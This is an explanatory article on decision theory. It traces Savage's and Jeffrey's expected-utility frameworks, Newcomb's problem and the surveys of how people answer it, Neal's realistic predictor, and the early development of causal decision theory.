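# Newcomb's problem and the dispute between causal and evidential decision theory

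## Rational choice before Newcomb's problem, 1954–1965

Decision theory is the study of how an agent ought to choose when she is not certain what her choices will lead to. Most decision theorists agree that she should weight the value of each act's possible outcomes by their probability and pick the act with the highest average, but they disagree about which probabilities to use. According to causal decision theory (CDT), she should choose the act with the best expected causal consequences. According to evidential decision theory (EDT), she should choose the act with the highest expected utility conditional on her performing it, that is, the act she would be happiest to learn that she was going to perform. The two theories agree about nearly every everyday choice but disagree about Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about two boxes and a reliable predictor that the philosopher Robert Nozick published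 in 1969.

Both sides of the dispute took most of their concepts and methods from two earlier books, the statistician Leonard Savage's *Foundations of Statistics* (1954; 1972 edition) and the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's *The Logic of Decision* (1965; 1990 edition).

### Credence, utility and expected utility

A credence is a degree of belief, measured as a probability between 0 and 1. Savage wanted to infer people's credences from their choices rather than from what they say about themselves. Suppose a man has a brown egg and a white egg, and someone offers him a dollar if the egg he picks turns out to be good. If he picks the brown egg, he thinks it is more likely to be good than the white one.

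Utility measures how much an agent wants an outcome, and choices between gambles can also fix its scale. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of a traveller who likes Cardiff best, Amsterdam least and Bangkok somewhere between. We can find Bangkok's utility by adjusting the odds of a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam until she likes the lottery exactly as much as a holiday in Bangkok. If that happens when the chance of Cardiff is 3/4, then Bangkok lies three quarters of the way up her scale, with Amsterdam at 0, Bangkok at 0.75 and Cardiff at 1. The numbers 1, 4 and 5 would do equally well, because only the relative distances between them matter.

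Savage combined credence and utility in a table. Each column is a state, a description of the world that leaves out nothing relevant to the choice. Each row is an act, and each cell holds the consequence of that act in that state. In his example, a cook has broken five good eggs into a bowl and has to decide what to do with a sixth, which may be rotten. The consequences below are Savage's, and the utilities in brackets are made up for illustration.

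| | Sixth egg good | Sixth egg rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | six-egg omelette (10) | no omelette, five good eggs lost (0) |
| Break it into a saucer | six-egg omelette, a saucer to wash (9) | five-egg omelette, a saucer to wash (7) |
| Throw it away | five-egg omelette, a good egg lost (7) | five-egg omelette (8) |

An act's expected utility is the average of the utilities in its row, with each weighted by the cook's credence in the state. In Savage's notation an act *f* is a function that attaches a consequence *f(s)* to each state *s*, so that

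$$EU(f) = \sum_s P(s)\,u(f(s))$$

If the cook's credence that the egg is good is 0.8, the expected utility of using the bowl is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8, that of using the saucer is 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 7 = 8.6, and that of throwing the egg away is 0.8 × 7 + 0.2 × 8 = 7.2. She should use the saucer, even though it is not the best act in either column.

### Dominance, and where it misleads

If one act is better than another in every state, it seems that an agent should choose it, whatever the probabilities of the states. This is the principle of dominance, and it sometimes lets her choose without calculating. Savage derived a version of it as a theorem, mainly from a postulate that expresses what he called the sure-thing principle. He introduced the idea with a businessman who is thinking of buying a property just before a presidential election. The man finds that he would buy if he knew that the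 Republican would win, and also if he knew that the Democrat would, so he buys without waiting for the result. Savage thought that hardly any other principle of choice outside logic was so readily accepted.

His formal postulate is a little different. If two acts have the same consequences whenever some event does not occur, the agent's preference between them should not depend on what those shared consequences are. For example, if two bets both pay ten pounds when it rains, which bet is better should depend only on what they pay if it stays dry. Raising the ten pounds to fifty in both bets should change nothing.

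Now consider a student who is deciding whether to study for an exam. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives his reasoning: if he is going to pass, studying is wasted effort, and if he is going to fail, studying is wasted effort too, so he had better not study. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, a chapter of the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, puts utilities on the same case:

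| | Will pass | Will fail |
|---|---|---|
| Study | 1 | −8 |
| Don't study | 5 | −2 |

Not studying is better by 4 in the first column and by 6 in the second. If passing has the same probability *p* in both rows, the expected value of not studying is higher by 4*p* + 6(1 − *p*), which is positive for any *p*. But using the same *p* for both rows is a mistake, because studying makes passing more likely.

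Jeffrey gave a higher-stakes example of the same mistake in a section of his book titled "Dominance, and a Fallacy", which the blog post *Commonplaces and Comments 5* (2011) goes through. The example is an argument that a country should disarm whether or not war is coming, because a nuclear war is worse than a war without nuclear weapons and an armed peace is worse than a disarmed one. The argument ignores deterrence. If weapons make war less likely, keeping them may be the better act. Jeffrey held that dominance needs an extra premise, that each state of the world has the same probability whichever act the agent performs. An advocate of disarmament can try to supply that premise, for instance by claiming that weapons raise the risk of accidental war by as much as they lower the risk of deliberate war, but the argument then depends on that claim as well as on the ranking of outcomes.

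Savage's formula has the premise built in, because it gives each state the same probability whichever act is chosen. The premise holds for the cook, whose egg is good or rotten before he touches it. It also holds for the businessman, so long as his purchase has no bearing on the election. (If buying would help elect a president he dreads, he might do well not to buy, even though he would buy once he knew the result, whichever way it went.) The framework suits problems in which the agent's acts do not affect the states, so the student has to recast his problem before he can use it.

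He can do so by choosing states that describe how passing depends on studying. Suppose he has a 90% chance of passing if he studies and a 20% chance if he does not, and suppose that studying could never make him fail an exam he would otherwise have passed. Then three states are left:

| | Passes either way (0.2) | Passes only if he studies (0.7) | Fails either way (0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study | 1 | 1 | −8 |
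| Don't study | 5 | −2 | −2 |

Not studying is now worse in the middle column, so it no longer dominates. Savage's formula now gives 0.2 + 0.7 − 0.8 = 0.1 for studying and 1 − 1.4 − 0.2 = −0.6 for not studying, so he should study.

The repair works, but to draw up the table the student first had to find states that his act would not affect, and Savage's formula does not help him find them. The Stanford Encyclopedia's article on decision theory treats this as a serious difficulty for Savage, who wanted to derive an agent's beliefs from her preferences. If the model is sound only once the agent has worked out which states are independent of her acts, then Savage has to assume some of her beliefs from the start.

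### Jeffrey's theory

Jeffrey let the student keep his first table and changed the weights. In place of the plain probability of a state he used its probability conditional on the act. The conditional probability of *S* given *A* is the probability of both together, divided by the probability of *A*:

$$P(S \mid A) = \frac{P(S \wedge A)}{P(A)}, \quad \text{provided } P(A) > 0$$

The value of an act *A* is then

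$$V(A) = \sum_S P(S \mid A)\,u(A \wedge S)$$

For the student, *V*(study) = 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and *V*(don't study) = 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6. This calculation gives the same figures as the three-column table without recasting anything.

Jeffrey called *V* "desirability". In his framework, the agent has credences and desires about propositions, which can be anything true or false, and an act is a proposition that she can make true. She may also prefer a sunny day tomorrow to a rainy one while knowing that she can't control the weather. *V* therefore measures how welcome it would be to learn that a proposition is true, and later writers often call it news value. The values depend only on the agent's own attitudes. Hájek, in *In Memory of Richard Jeffrey*, stresses that the framework is tolerant, since it requires her attitudes to fit together but allows her to prefer the destruction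 of the world to scratching a finger.

Part of the theory's attraction is that any division of the possibilities into states will do. Suppose one splits a state *S* into finer states *T*₁, *T*₂ and so on. The value of performing *A* in *S* is itself an average over the finer cases:

$$u(A \wedge S) = \sum_j P(T_j \mid A \wedge S)\,u(A \wedge S \wedge T_j)$$

Substituting this into the formula for *V* gives the same formula summed over the finer states, because *P*(*S* | *A*) × *P*(*T*ⱼ | *A* ∧ *S*) equals *P*(*S* ∧ *T*ⱼ | *A*). The total is unchanged, which is why the student's two tables had to agree. An agent can even use the outcomes as her states. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* describes a case where this is convenient. An agent chooses between ten pounds for certain and a coin toss for twenty pounds or nothing, and nobody will toss the coin if she takes the ten pounds. The states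 are hard to specify, because if she takes the ten pounds there is no fact about how the coin lands. With Jeffrey's formula she needs only the probability of each prize given each choice, and both options have a value of ten.

The theory's other attraction is that it needs no concept of cause. Jeffrey wrote in a later chapter, *Decision*, that "notions of causal influence" play no part in the theory of his 1965 book. Many philosophers saw this as a gain, since conditional probability has an exact definition, while causation has never had one that everybody accepts. Bertrand Russell had wanted to drop the word "cause" from philosophy. Jeffrey could also do without some of the odder acts in Savage's system. Savage's proof requires the agent to have preferences over every possible assignment of consequences to states, including an "act" that brings her a miserable wet stroll on a dry day.

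The mathematician Ethan Bolker proved the main theorem for Jeffrey's system, which shows when an agent's preferences fit the formula. One drawback of the system is that those preferences usually don't determine a unique set of credences, and the Stanford Encyclopedia suggests that this is one reason economists have largely ignored the theory. Another is that the agent must assign probabilities to her own acts while she is still deciding among them, which seemed a minor oddity in 1965 but later mattered a good deal.

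Jeffrey's theory in *The Logic of Decision* "came to be known as 'evidential decision theory'", in Hájek's words. The dispute between evidential and causal decision theory had not yet begun in 1965, so Jeffrey did not set out to take a side in it.

### Correlation without causation

A conditional probability reflects how strongly one event is evidence for another, whether or not it causes the other. For example, suppose a coin is equally likely to be one that lands heads 80% of the time or one that lands heads 20% of the time. Before any toss, the probability of heads on either toss is 0.5. The probability of heads on both of the first two tosses is half of 0.64 plus half of 0.04, or 0.34, so the probability of heads on the second toss given heads on the first is 0.34 / 0.5 = 0.68. The probability rises because heads on the first toss is evidence that the coin favors heads, even though the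 first toss has no effect on the second.

Two events can also go together because a third event produces both, and the third is then their common cause. Jeffrey's example comes from the statistician R. A. Fisher, who in the 1950s urged people to take seriously the idea that smoking does not cause lung cancer. Perhaps, Fisher thought, a gene inclines people to smoke and independently gives them cancer. He was wrong about smoking, but the hypothesis is coherent, and Jeffrey gave it numbers. Say that 30% of people have the bad form of the gene. Of these, 90% smoke and 20% get cancer. Among everyone else 50% smoke and 1% get cancer. Within each group smoking makes no difference to the risk. Then

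$$P(\text{cancer} \mid \text{smoke}) = \frac{0.3 \times 0.9 \times 0.2 + 0.7 \times 0.5 \times 0.01}{0.3 \times 0.9 + 0.7 \times 0.5} \approx 0.093$$

and the same calculation for people who do not smoke gives 0.025. Smokers get cancer nearly four times as often, though not one of them gets it from smoking.

The difference vanishes once one knows about the gene. Among people with the bad form, the probability of cancer is 0.2 for smokers and non-smokers alike, and among the rest it is 0.01 for both. Philosophers describe this by saying that the gene screens off smoking from cancer. In general, *C* screens off *A* from *E* when, for someone who already knows *C*, learning *A* does not change the probability of *E*:

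$$P(E \mid A \wedge C) = P(E \mid C)$$

Likewise, the first toss tells someone who knows the coin's bias nothing more about the second. If she knows she has the 80% coin, she will put the chance of heads on the second toss at 0.8, whatever happened on the first.

Suppose a smoker believes Fisher's hypothesis but does not know which form of the gene she has, and must decide whether to quit. She enjoys smoking and dreads cancer. With the utilities that Jeffrey assigned, quitting has a *V* 1.8 higher than smoking, because quitting is a sign of the good form of the gene. But if she learned she had the bad form, smoking would have the higher *V* by 4.2, and if she learned she had the good form, by 4.96. Like the businessman, she knows she would make the same choice either way, yet Jeffrey's formula ranks quitting higher as long as she does not know which form she has.

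The smoker may use dominance reasoning, as the businessman did, only if the states are independent of her acts, and *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* distinguishes two readings of that premise. If independence is probabilistic, the premise fails, because her credence that she has the bad gene is higher given that she smokes. She then can't use dominance, and she should quit. If independence is causal, the premise holds, because nothing she does now can alter her genes, so dominance applies and she should go on smoking. Both readings give the same result for the student with his exam, because studying is evidence that he will pass precisely because it helps cause him to pass. Defenders of EDT take the first reading and defenders of CDT the second, and their dispute begins with cases like the smoker's, where an act is evidence for a state that it does not influence.

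## Newcomb's problem and how people answer it, 1963–2026

William Newcomb, a physicist at the Lawrence Livermore Laboratory in California, devised the best-known case in which an act is evidence for a state that it does not influence. His friend Martin Kruskal, of Princeton University, told Robert Nozick about it at a cocktail party in 1963. Nozick later called it "the most consequential party I have attended", as Slate recalled when he died. He wrote about the puzzle in his dissertation and published it in 1969 as "Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice". He was not satisfied with his own answer and hoped that someone would find a solution that would let him stop thinking about the problem.

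### The two arguments

An agent has two boxes in front of her. One contains $1,000, and the other, which is opaque, contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). A being has already examined her and predicted what she will do. If he predicted that she would take only the opaque box, he put the million in it. If he predicted that she would take both, or that she would let a coin or some other random event decide, he left it empty. He has predicted many people's choices in this situation correctly, and she is almost certain that he has predicted hers correctly too. In Gardner's *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*, a 1974 *Scientific American* column made up mostly of Nozick's replies to readers, Nozick suggested thinking of the being as a graduate student from another planet testing a theory of human psychology.

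| | He predicted one box | He predicted two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The argument for one-boxing uses Jeffrey's formula. Let *r* be the probability that the prediction is correct, and suppose it is the same whichever choice she makes. To keep things simple, suppose also that each extra dollar is worth the same to her. Then

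$$V(\text{one box}) = r \times 1{,}000{,}000 + (1-r) \times 0 = 1{,}000{,}000\,r$$

$$V(\text{two boxes}) = (1-r) \times 1{,}001{,}000 + r \times 1{,}000 = 1{,}000{,}000\,(1-r) + 1{,}000$$

At *r* = 0.99 these come to $990,000 and $11,000. One-boxing has the higher *V* whenever 2,000,000*r* > 1,001,000, or *r* > 0.5005. EDT therefore recommends one-boxing even when the predictor is only slightly more accurate than a coin toss. At *r* = 0.51 the values are $510,000 and $491,000. The threshold depends on the ratio of the prizes. With *K* dollars in the first box and a possible *M* in the opaque one, it is 1/2 + *K*/(2*M*), so it rises to 0.55 if the large prize is only ten times the small one.

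The argument for two-boxing doesn't use probabilities. The opaque box already contains either $1,000,000 or nothing, and nothing the player does now will change that. If the million is there, two-boxing pays $1,001,000 and one-boxing pays $1,000,000. If it isn't, two-boxing pays $1,000 and one-boxing pays nothing. In either case, the player gets $1,000 more by taking both boxes.

*Divine Foreknowledge and Newcomb's Paradox* (Craig, 1987) sets out the details Nozick added to make each argument harder to resist. To support taking one box, he supposes that everyone who did so earlier became a millionaire, and that all the "shrewdies" who took both got $1,000. If the chooser then takes both, an onlooker would be wise to bet, at high odds, that she will get only $1,000. If there were a delay before she got the money, she ought to offer that bet herself. To support taking both, he supposes that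 the far side of the opaque box is glass and that a friend sitting behind it can see whether the million is there. Whatever the friend sees, he hopes she will take both boxes.

The bet shows that a two-boxer need not think she can outwit the predictor. Many readers who wrote to *Scientific American* thought two-boxers were trying to do this, and Nozick corrected them in Gardner's column. A two-boxer expects the opaque box to be empty, and she takes both boxes because she thinks she would otherwise get nothing.

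Some people try to avoid the second argument by drawing the table differently, with columns for whether the prediction is right or wrong:

| | His prediction is right | His prediction is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

Neither row is now better in both columns. But a right prediction means a full box in the top row and an empty box in the bottom row, so the new columns hide the fact that two-boxing pays $1,000 more whatever the box contains. They also describe something she can influence. If the box is full, she will make the prediction right by taking one box and wrong by taking both. The columns are therefore not the states that Savage's formula requires, although they resemble them because the prediction is equally likely to be right whichever choice she makes. Schmidtz and Wright (2008), in *What Nozick Did for Decision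 Theory*, conclude that such a table is a mistake insofar as it fails to reveal a dominant option. Defenders of EDT can agree without changing their recommendation, since *V* is the same in both tables, as it was for the student and his exam. They and two-boxers still disagree about whether dominance reasoning requires probabilistic or causal independence.

### Nozick's case for taking both boxes

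Nozick considered a rule that would have settled Newcomb's problem in favour of one-boxing. Under this rule, an agent may use dominance only if the states are probabilistically independent of her acts, and must otherwise maximize expected utility with conditional probabilities. Many of Gardner's readers proposed the same rule, but Nozick had already rejected it in 1969 because of cases like the following.

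A man knows that his father was either S or T. S died young of a painful hereditary disease, and T did not have it. If S was his father, the man has inherited the disease, along with a tendency towards scholarship that comes from the same gene. He has to choose between graduate school and a career in baseball, and he would slightly prefer graduate school whether or not he is going to die young. Craig gives the outcomes these values:

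| | S is his father | T is his father |
|---|---|---|
| Graduate school | −20 | 100 |
| Baseball | −25 | 95 |

Graduate school is better by 5 in each column. Suppose, for illustration, that the probability that S is his father is 0.9 given that he chooses graduate school and 0.1 given that he chooses baseball. Then *V*(graduate school) = 0.9 × (−20) + 0.1 × 100 = −8, while *V*(baseball) = 0.1 × (−25) + 0.9 × 95 = 83. The rule therefore recommends baseball because that choice would be good news about his parentage, even though it won't change who his father was. Nozick called this reasoning "perfectly wild".

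Nozick concluded that dominance reasoning is legitimate when the agent's acts do not influence the states, even if the acts are evidence about the states. It does not matter whether the states are already settled. The predictor could make his prediction, wait until the agent had chosen, and then fill the box according to his prediction. Her choice would still have no influence on what he put in it.

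Nozick pointed out a weakness in his own example. If the gene gives people a taste for scholarship, the man's preference for the academic life is already evidence that he has it. Choosing baseball out of fear of the gene would hardly be evidence that he lacks it. Defenders of EDT later developed this observation into a general reply, the tickle defence. A better example would need a gene for which the choice was the only evidence, and Nozick admitted that he did not know how to work out the details coherently.

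He also did not think that a parallel case could settle the argument alone, since whatever makes one case clear and another difficult may also be a reason to decide them differently. He wrote in Gardner's column that anyone who offers a parallel must explain why the difficult case seems difficult. He held one-boxers to the same standard when they claimed that Newcomb's problem was equivalent to a game in which the human moves first and openly. His own explanation began with what the predictor's belief is about. The million is in the box because the predictor believed the chooser would one-box, so explaining why it is there requires mentioning that act. This can leave her feeling that her act influences the contents, even if she grants that it doesn't.

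Nozick took both boxes, though without much confidence. He thought the problem would divide people only if the predictor was almost certain to be right, and he presumed everyone would take both boxes if the probability were only 0.6. The statistician Radford Neal disputes this in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (2026). He thinks many people would still take one box at 0.6, and he points out that philosophers often discuss a predictor who is right 90% of the time. At *r* = 0.6, *V* is $600,000 for one-boxing and $401,000 for two-boxing, so anyone who takes one box at 0.99 but both at 0.6 is not simply maximizing *V*.

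### Replies in the 1970s

Maya Bar-Hillel and Avishai Margalit defended one-boxing in "Newcomb's Paradox Revisited" (1972), which Johnson (2025) quotes in *Newcomb's Paradox*. They observed that whether an option is dominant depends on how one divides the possibilities. They also said it does not matter whether someone else already knows what is in the box, as long as the agent does not. They admitted that one-boxing leaves an uneasy feeling, because it seems to amount to believing in backwards causation.

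They dealt with the unease by questioning whether the agent has a free choice at all. If such a predictor existed, they thought, his record would be evidence that she does not. She would still have the illusion of choosing, however, and could do no better than to act as if the choice were real and pick the strategy that seems to serve her interests best. They ended by inviting the reader to take one box and join the "millionaires' club".

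A two-boxer can accept nearly all of this. Even if the agent should act as if her choice were free, she still has to ask which choice serves her interests, which was the point in dispute. The invitation to join the millionaires relies on the fact that one-boxers usually end up richer, which became an argument in its own right. The economist William Bamberger, one of Gardner's readers, answered that one-boxers were comparing the average winnings of two groups of people, when they should have been comparing what one person would get from each of her two options.

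In 1975 the philosopher Isaac Levi argued that the usual description of the problem does not contain enough information to solve it. As Schmidtz and Wright explain his point, saying that the predictor is right 90% of the time most naturally means that 90% of the people he predicts will take one box do so. The calculation of *V* needs the probability that he predicted one box given that the agent takes one box, which the 90% figure does not determine.

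A predictor who always predicts one-boxing shows why this matters. Gardner's readers favoured one-boxing by about five to two, so, as Slate points out, such a predictor would have correctly predicted the choices of about 70% of those who took a side. But he would put the million in the opaque box every time, so taking only that box would be no evidence that it was full, and EDT would recommend taking both.

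The difficulty can arise even if the predictor is right 90% of the time about each of his two predictions. Suppose that 100,000 people play and that he predicts one-boxing for only ten of them:

| | Take one box | Take both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| He predicts one box (10 people) | 9 | 1 |
| He predicts two boxes (99,990 people) | 9,999 | 89,991 |

Nine of the 10,008 people who take one box find a million dollars, so the average winnings for the whole group are about $899. The people who take both boxes average about $1,011. By EDT's own standard, a player who knew only these figures would do better to take both boxes.

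Most later writers have dealt with Levi's complaint by stipulating, as in the calculation above, that *r* is the probability of a correct prediction given each choice. Neal does the same and considers this the natural assumption, because *r* then describes the predictor's skill and does not depend on how many people take one box.

In *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?* (2010), Wolpert and Benford revived the charge in another form. They argued that one-boxers and two-boxers are solving different problems because they make different assumptions about how the choice and the prediction are related. As Neal describes their account, the two-boxer's problem treats the prediction and the choice as probabilistically independent. Neal objects that this would leave the predictor with no skill, and that a two-boxer doesn't need to assume it. She can agree that her choice is excellent evidence about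 the prediction and deny only that her choice affects it.

### Whether a perfect predictor changes the problem

If the predictor is certain to be right, two of the four outcomes in the first table, $0 and $1,001,000, have zero probability. The agent can then seem to be simply choosing between a million dollars and a thousand, and taking the thousand may seem foolish.

On the other hand, the extra $1,000 doesn't disappear as the predictor's reliability, *r*, approaches 1. If the opaque box is full, the two boxes together hold $1,001,000, however reliable the predictor is. The two-boxer's argument is therefore the same at *r* = 0.999999 as at 0.99, and it would be strange for the last millionth to reverse it.

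How the predictor becomes infallible seems to matter more. Nozick was happy to take one box if the predictor sees the future, since such a predictor is no more likely to be wrong than somebody watching the agent choose. Craig, a philosopher of religion, identifies the predictor with God, who knows in advance what everyone will do. He reasons that if the agent were to take both boxes, God would have believed that she would and left the opaque box empty, and that if she were to take only the opaque box, God would have filled it. Craig denies that this involves backwards causation. He says her choice does not cause God's earlier belief but makes it true, just as tomorrow's rain makes it true today that it will rain tomorrow.

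Craig's argument depends on what we hold fixed when we ask what would have happened if the player had chosen differently. If we hold God's accuracy fixed, his past beliefs would have been different, and Craig is right. If we hold the past fixed, as the philosopher David Lewis thought we should, the contents of the box would have been the same and God would have been wrong. Lewis therefore believed that a one-boxer ends up $1,000 poorer than if she had taken both boxes.

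Newcomb thought of a twist meant to embarrass people who believe in backwards causation. The predictor writes a whole number on a slip of paper and puts it in the opaque box, and the agent gets the million only if the number is prime. He writes a prime if and only if he predicts one-boxing. The objection is that her choice surely can't determine whether a number is prime. Nozick replied that a believer in backwards causation need not think it can, because her choice would affect which number the predictor wrote.

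Other people think a perfect predictor makes the problem meaningless. Thirteen of the first 148 readers who wrote to *Scientific American* thought the problem's conditions were impossible or inconsistent, and four more thought the predictor could not exist without a contradiction. Some of them argued that the agent isn't making a real choice if her decision is almost certainly predictable. Nozick thought this argument was hard to assess, since nobody has a satisfactory account of what makes an act free, and he noted that predictability does not logically imply determinism. Neal leaves the perfect predictor out of his analysis. Even if one were physically possible, he finds it hard to see how an agent could be absolutely certain she was facing one.

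### Whether the problem could arise in real life

If EDT and CDT disagree whenever *r* is above 0.5005, the predictor does not need supernatural powers. Even so, several philosophers have doubted that anyone could face Newcomb's problem. Arif Ahmed, who defends EDT, called it a "science-fictional situation", and José Luis Bermúdez said that anyone who uses the problem against EDT should describe a case in which a rational agent would have the required conditional probabilities. Neal tried to meet that challenge in a paper of August 2026.

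Neal lists thirteen conditions for a proper Newcomb problem. The participants are human, and some will take one box while others will take two. The predictor is part of the physical world and cannot see the future. He fills the boxes before the participant starts her final deliberation, and she then has plenty of time to think and is free to change her mind. He is equally accurate for one-boxers and two-boxers, and she knows how accurate he is. She cares only about the money she will get on this occasion, so she has no reason to build a reputation as a one-boxer.

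The hardest condition to satisfy is that, given her choice, nothing the chooser knows about herself should change the probability that the prediction is correct. Neal illustrates how a story can break this condition with an example from Viger, Hefer and Viger (2019), in which an oracle named Cassandra asks a contestant only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy. The contestant says yes, takes both boxes and finds the opaque one empty. The story seems to make fun of her, but her classmates have just scoffed at a one-boxer, so she can work out before choosing that Cassandra will have expected her to take both. She is almost in the position of someone who can see that the box is empty, and supporters of both EDT and CDT would generally advise her to take both boxes.

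Neal's own predictor also sorts people into categories, but it uses many attributes at once, such as where they were born, how tall they are and whether they have taken a philosophy course. None of these has to cause the choice, as long as people in different categories choose differently on average. In one of Neal's examples, 80% of the population falls in a category where 5% of people take one box, and the other 20% falls in a category where 55% do.

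If the predictor goes with the majority in each category, he correctly predicts 73% of one-boxers and 89% of two-boxers. To make the two figures equal, he has to predict at random for some people. If he predicts one-boxing for everyone in the second category and for a randomly chosen 13.9% of the first, he correctly predicts 77% of both one-boxers and two-boxers. With *r* = 0.77, *V* is $770,000 for one-boxing and $231,000 for two-boxing.

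To make these predictions, the predictor has to know how people in each category behave when the money is real, and asking them what they would do is unreliable. Neal suggests deceiving people instead. The predictor tells a large sample of people that he already has a certain accuracy, supports this with false testimony from supposed earlier players, and watches what they choose. If their behaviour would not let him reach that accuracy, he tries again on new people with a lower figure. Neal expects that he will eventually find a figure that is true when people believe it, after which he no longer needs to lie about his accuracy.

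The participant also must not know both which category she is in and how often the predictor expects one-boxing from that category. If she knew both, she would know the probability that her box was full, and her choice would give her no further evidence. The scenario still works if she knows the predictor's overall accuracy.

Neal believes that once people see how such a predictor works, they will find it clear that they should take both boxes. The Slate writer had the same reaction. He would certainly take both against a human predictor who relied on statistics about left-handers and Republicans, but would probably take one box against a genie or a god. These intuitions carry some weight against EDT, which recommends one-boxing even against the statistician. But a committed one-boxer can reply that 77% accuracy is still evidence, however ordinary its source, and Neal's scenario refutes her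 only if she shares his intuition. The scenario does show, against those who dismiss the problem as impossible, that a moderately accurate predictor is possible. Neal thinks that a nearly perfect one would have to simulate the participant's thoughts, and that this would change what CDT recommends.

### How people choose

Nozick tried the problem on friends and students. Nearly all of them found the answer obvious, he reported, but they "seem to divide almost evenly on the problem", and many thought that the other half was just being silly. Later counts have mostly shown a lead for one side or the other, depending on who was asked:

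| Group | One box | Two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| First 148 letters to *Scientific American*, 1973 | 60% | 25% |
| *Guardian* readers, 2016 (31,854 votes) | 53.5% | 46.5% |
| Philosophers, 2009 (931) | 21.3% | 31.4% |
| Philosophers, 2020 (1,071) | 31.2% | 39.0% |
| Decision theorists, 2020 (48) | 21% | 73% |

The figures for letters come from Gardner's column, which reported 89 one-boxers and 37 two-boxers. Five of the other letter writers recommended cheating. The figures for the *Guardian* poll and the 2009 survey come from Johnson. Magazine and newspaper readers chose whether to reply, so their answers may not be typical of the public.

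The 2020 figures for professional philosophers are from the PhilPapers survey, which covered many questions in philosophy. In PhilPeople's *Survey Results*, 30.8% of those who answered the question on Newcomb's problem chose some other response. The percentages add up to slightly more than 100 because respondents could endorse more than one answer. Another 714 skipped the question or said they did not know enough about it.

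Both camps were larger in 2020 than in 2009, but the later survey covered a wider range of departments. The forum post *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results* gives separate 2020 figures for departments comparable to those surveyed in 2009. Among the 470 philosophers in that group, 43% favoured two boxes and 28% favoured one, so the wider sample doesn't fully explain the growth of both camps. The post also gives the figure for decision theorists, who prefer two-boxing by a much larger margin than other philosophers. Decision theorists have presumably thought hardest about the arguments, but the sample included only 48 of them, and people who already find causal reasoning natural may be more likely to enter a field where CDT is popular.

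All these people were answering a hypothetical question. Neal describes an experiment, reported in 1992 by the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky, in which people instead played for points worth money. Forty participants spent about 40 minutes answering questions on a computer, mostly about prisoner's dilemmas. In these games, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The experimenters then offered a bonus problem, saying that a program from MIT had analysed the participants' earlier answers and predicted their next choice. Box A contained 20 points, and Box B contained either 250 points or nothing. The experimenters said that so far, 92% of people who took only Box B had found 250 points in it, compared with 17% of those who took both.

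On those figures, one-boxing was worth an average of 230 points (0.92 × 250) and two-boxing was worth 62.5 (0.17 × 250 + 20). Of the participants, 65% took one box and 35% took both.

There was no such program. Shafir and Tversky later found that a simple rule based on the earlier answers would have correctly predicted the choices of 70% of the one-boxers and 71% of the two-boxers. Neal thinks these figures are probably too high, because Shafir and Tversky chose the rule using the same 40 people they tested it on, but the figures suggest that a real predictor could be more than 0.5005 accurate. He has more serious doubts about whether the participants were facing Newcomb's problem. The stakes were about a dollar, so some participants may have cared about things other than the money, and the participants probably spent little time on their choice.

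Even so, the rest of the experiment offers a possible explanation for one-boxing that does not involve EDT. Shafir and Tversky found that some people cooperated in a prisoner's dilemma when they did not know what the other player had done, although they would have defected if they had known, whichever choice he had made. These people were doing the opposite of Savage's businessman, who bought without waiting for the election result. Shafir and Tversky speculated that some one-boxers likewise would take both boxes if they knew whether the opaque box was full or empty, but do not reason through the two cases while its contents are unknown.

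Nozick eventually decided that few people are entirely confident in either argument. By the 1990s, according to Slate, he was saying that even resolute two-boxers would take one box if the smaller prize were $1, and that nearly all one-boxers would take both if it were $900,000. But CDT still recommends two-boxing when the smaller prize is $1, because two-boxing is still dominant. EDT still recommends one-boxing when the smaller prize is $900,000 and the predictor is right 99% of the time, because *V* is $990,000 for one-boxing and $910,000 for two-boxing. Nozick proposed giving both arguments some weight, so that the choice could depend on the size of the prizes.

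## Causal decision theory takes shape, 1972–1999

Nozick defended two-boxing with the principle of dominance. But in most decisions no act dominates, because each is better in some states and worse in others. Philosophers who agreed with Nozick about two-boxing therefore still needed a formula for expected utility, and from 1972 onwards they proposed several. Like Jeffrey's formula, each of these averages utilities, but it weights them by probabilities that reflect what an act would bring about rather than what it is evidence for.

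### Stalnaker's letter and the two kinds of expected utility

In 1968 the philosopher Robert Stalnaker published an account of conditionals such as "if she struck this match, it would light". On his account, the conditional is true if the match lights in the possible world that is most like the actual one among those where she strikes it. In 1972, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, he wrote to David Lewis suggesting that such conditionals could bring expected utility into line with dominance in Newcomb's problem. Where Jeffrey had used *P*(*S* | *A*), the probability of the state given the act, Stalnaker used the probability that the state would obtain if the agent performed the act. If *A* □→ *S* stands for "if I did *A*, *S* would obtain", his formula is

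$$U(A) = \sum_S P(A \mathrel{\Box\!\rightarrow} S)\,u(A \wedge S)$$

A player who learns that she is going to take one box becomes confident that the million is there. But taking one box does not put it there, so "if I took one box, the million would be there" is true only if the million is there already. The same goes for "if I took both boxes, the million would be there". Both conditionals therefore have the same probability, which is simply her credence *p* that the box is full:

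$$U(\text{one box}) = p \times 1{,}000{,}000 + (1-p) \times 0 = 1{,}000{,}000\,p$$

$$U(\text{two boxes}) = p \times 1{,}001{,}000 + (1-p) \times 1{,}000 = 1{,}000{,}000\,p + 1{,}000$$

Two-boxing is worth $1,000 more than one-boxing for every value of *p*. At *p* = 0.5, one-boxing is worth $500,000 and two-boxing $501,000. A player who is sure she is the two-boxing type might put *p* at 0.01, which makes the values $10,000 and $11,000. In the calculation of *V*, by contrast, the probability of a full box was *r* in one row and 1 − *r* in the other.

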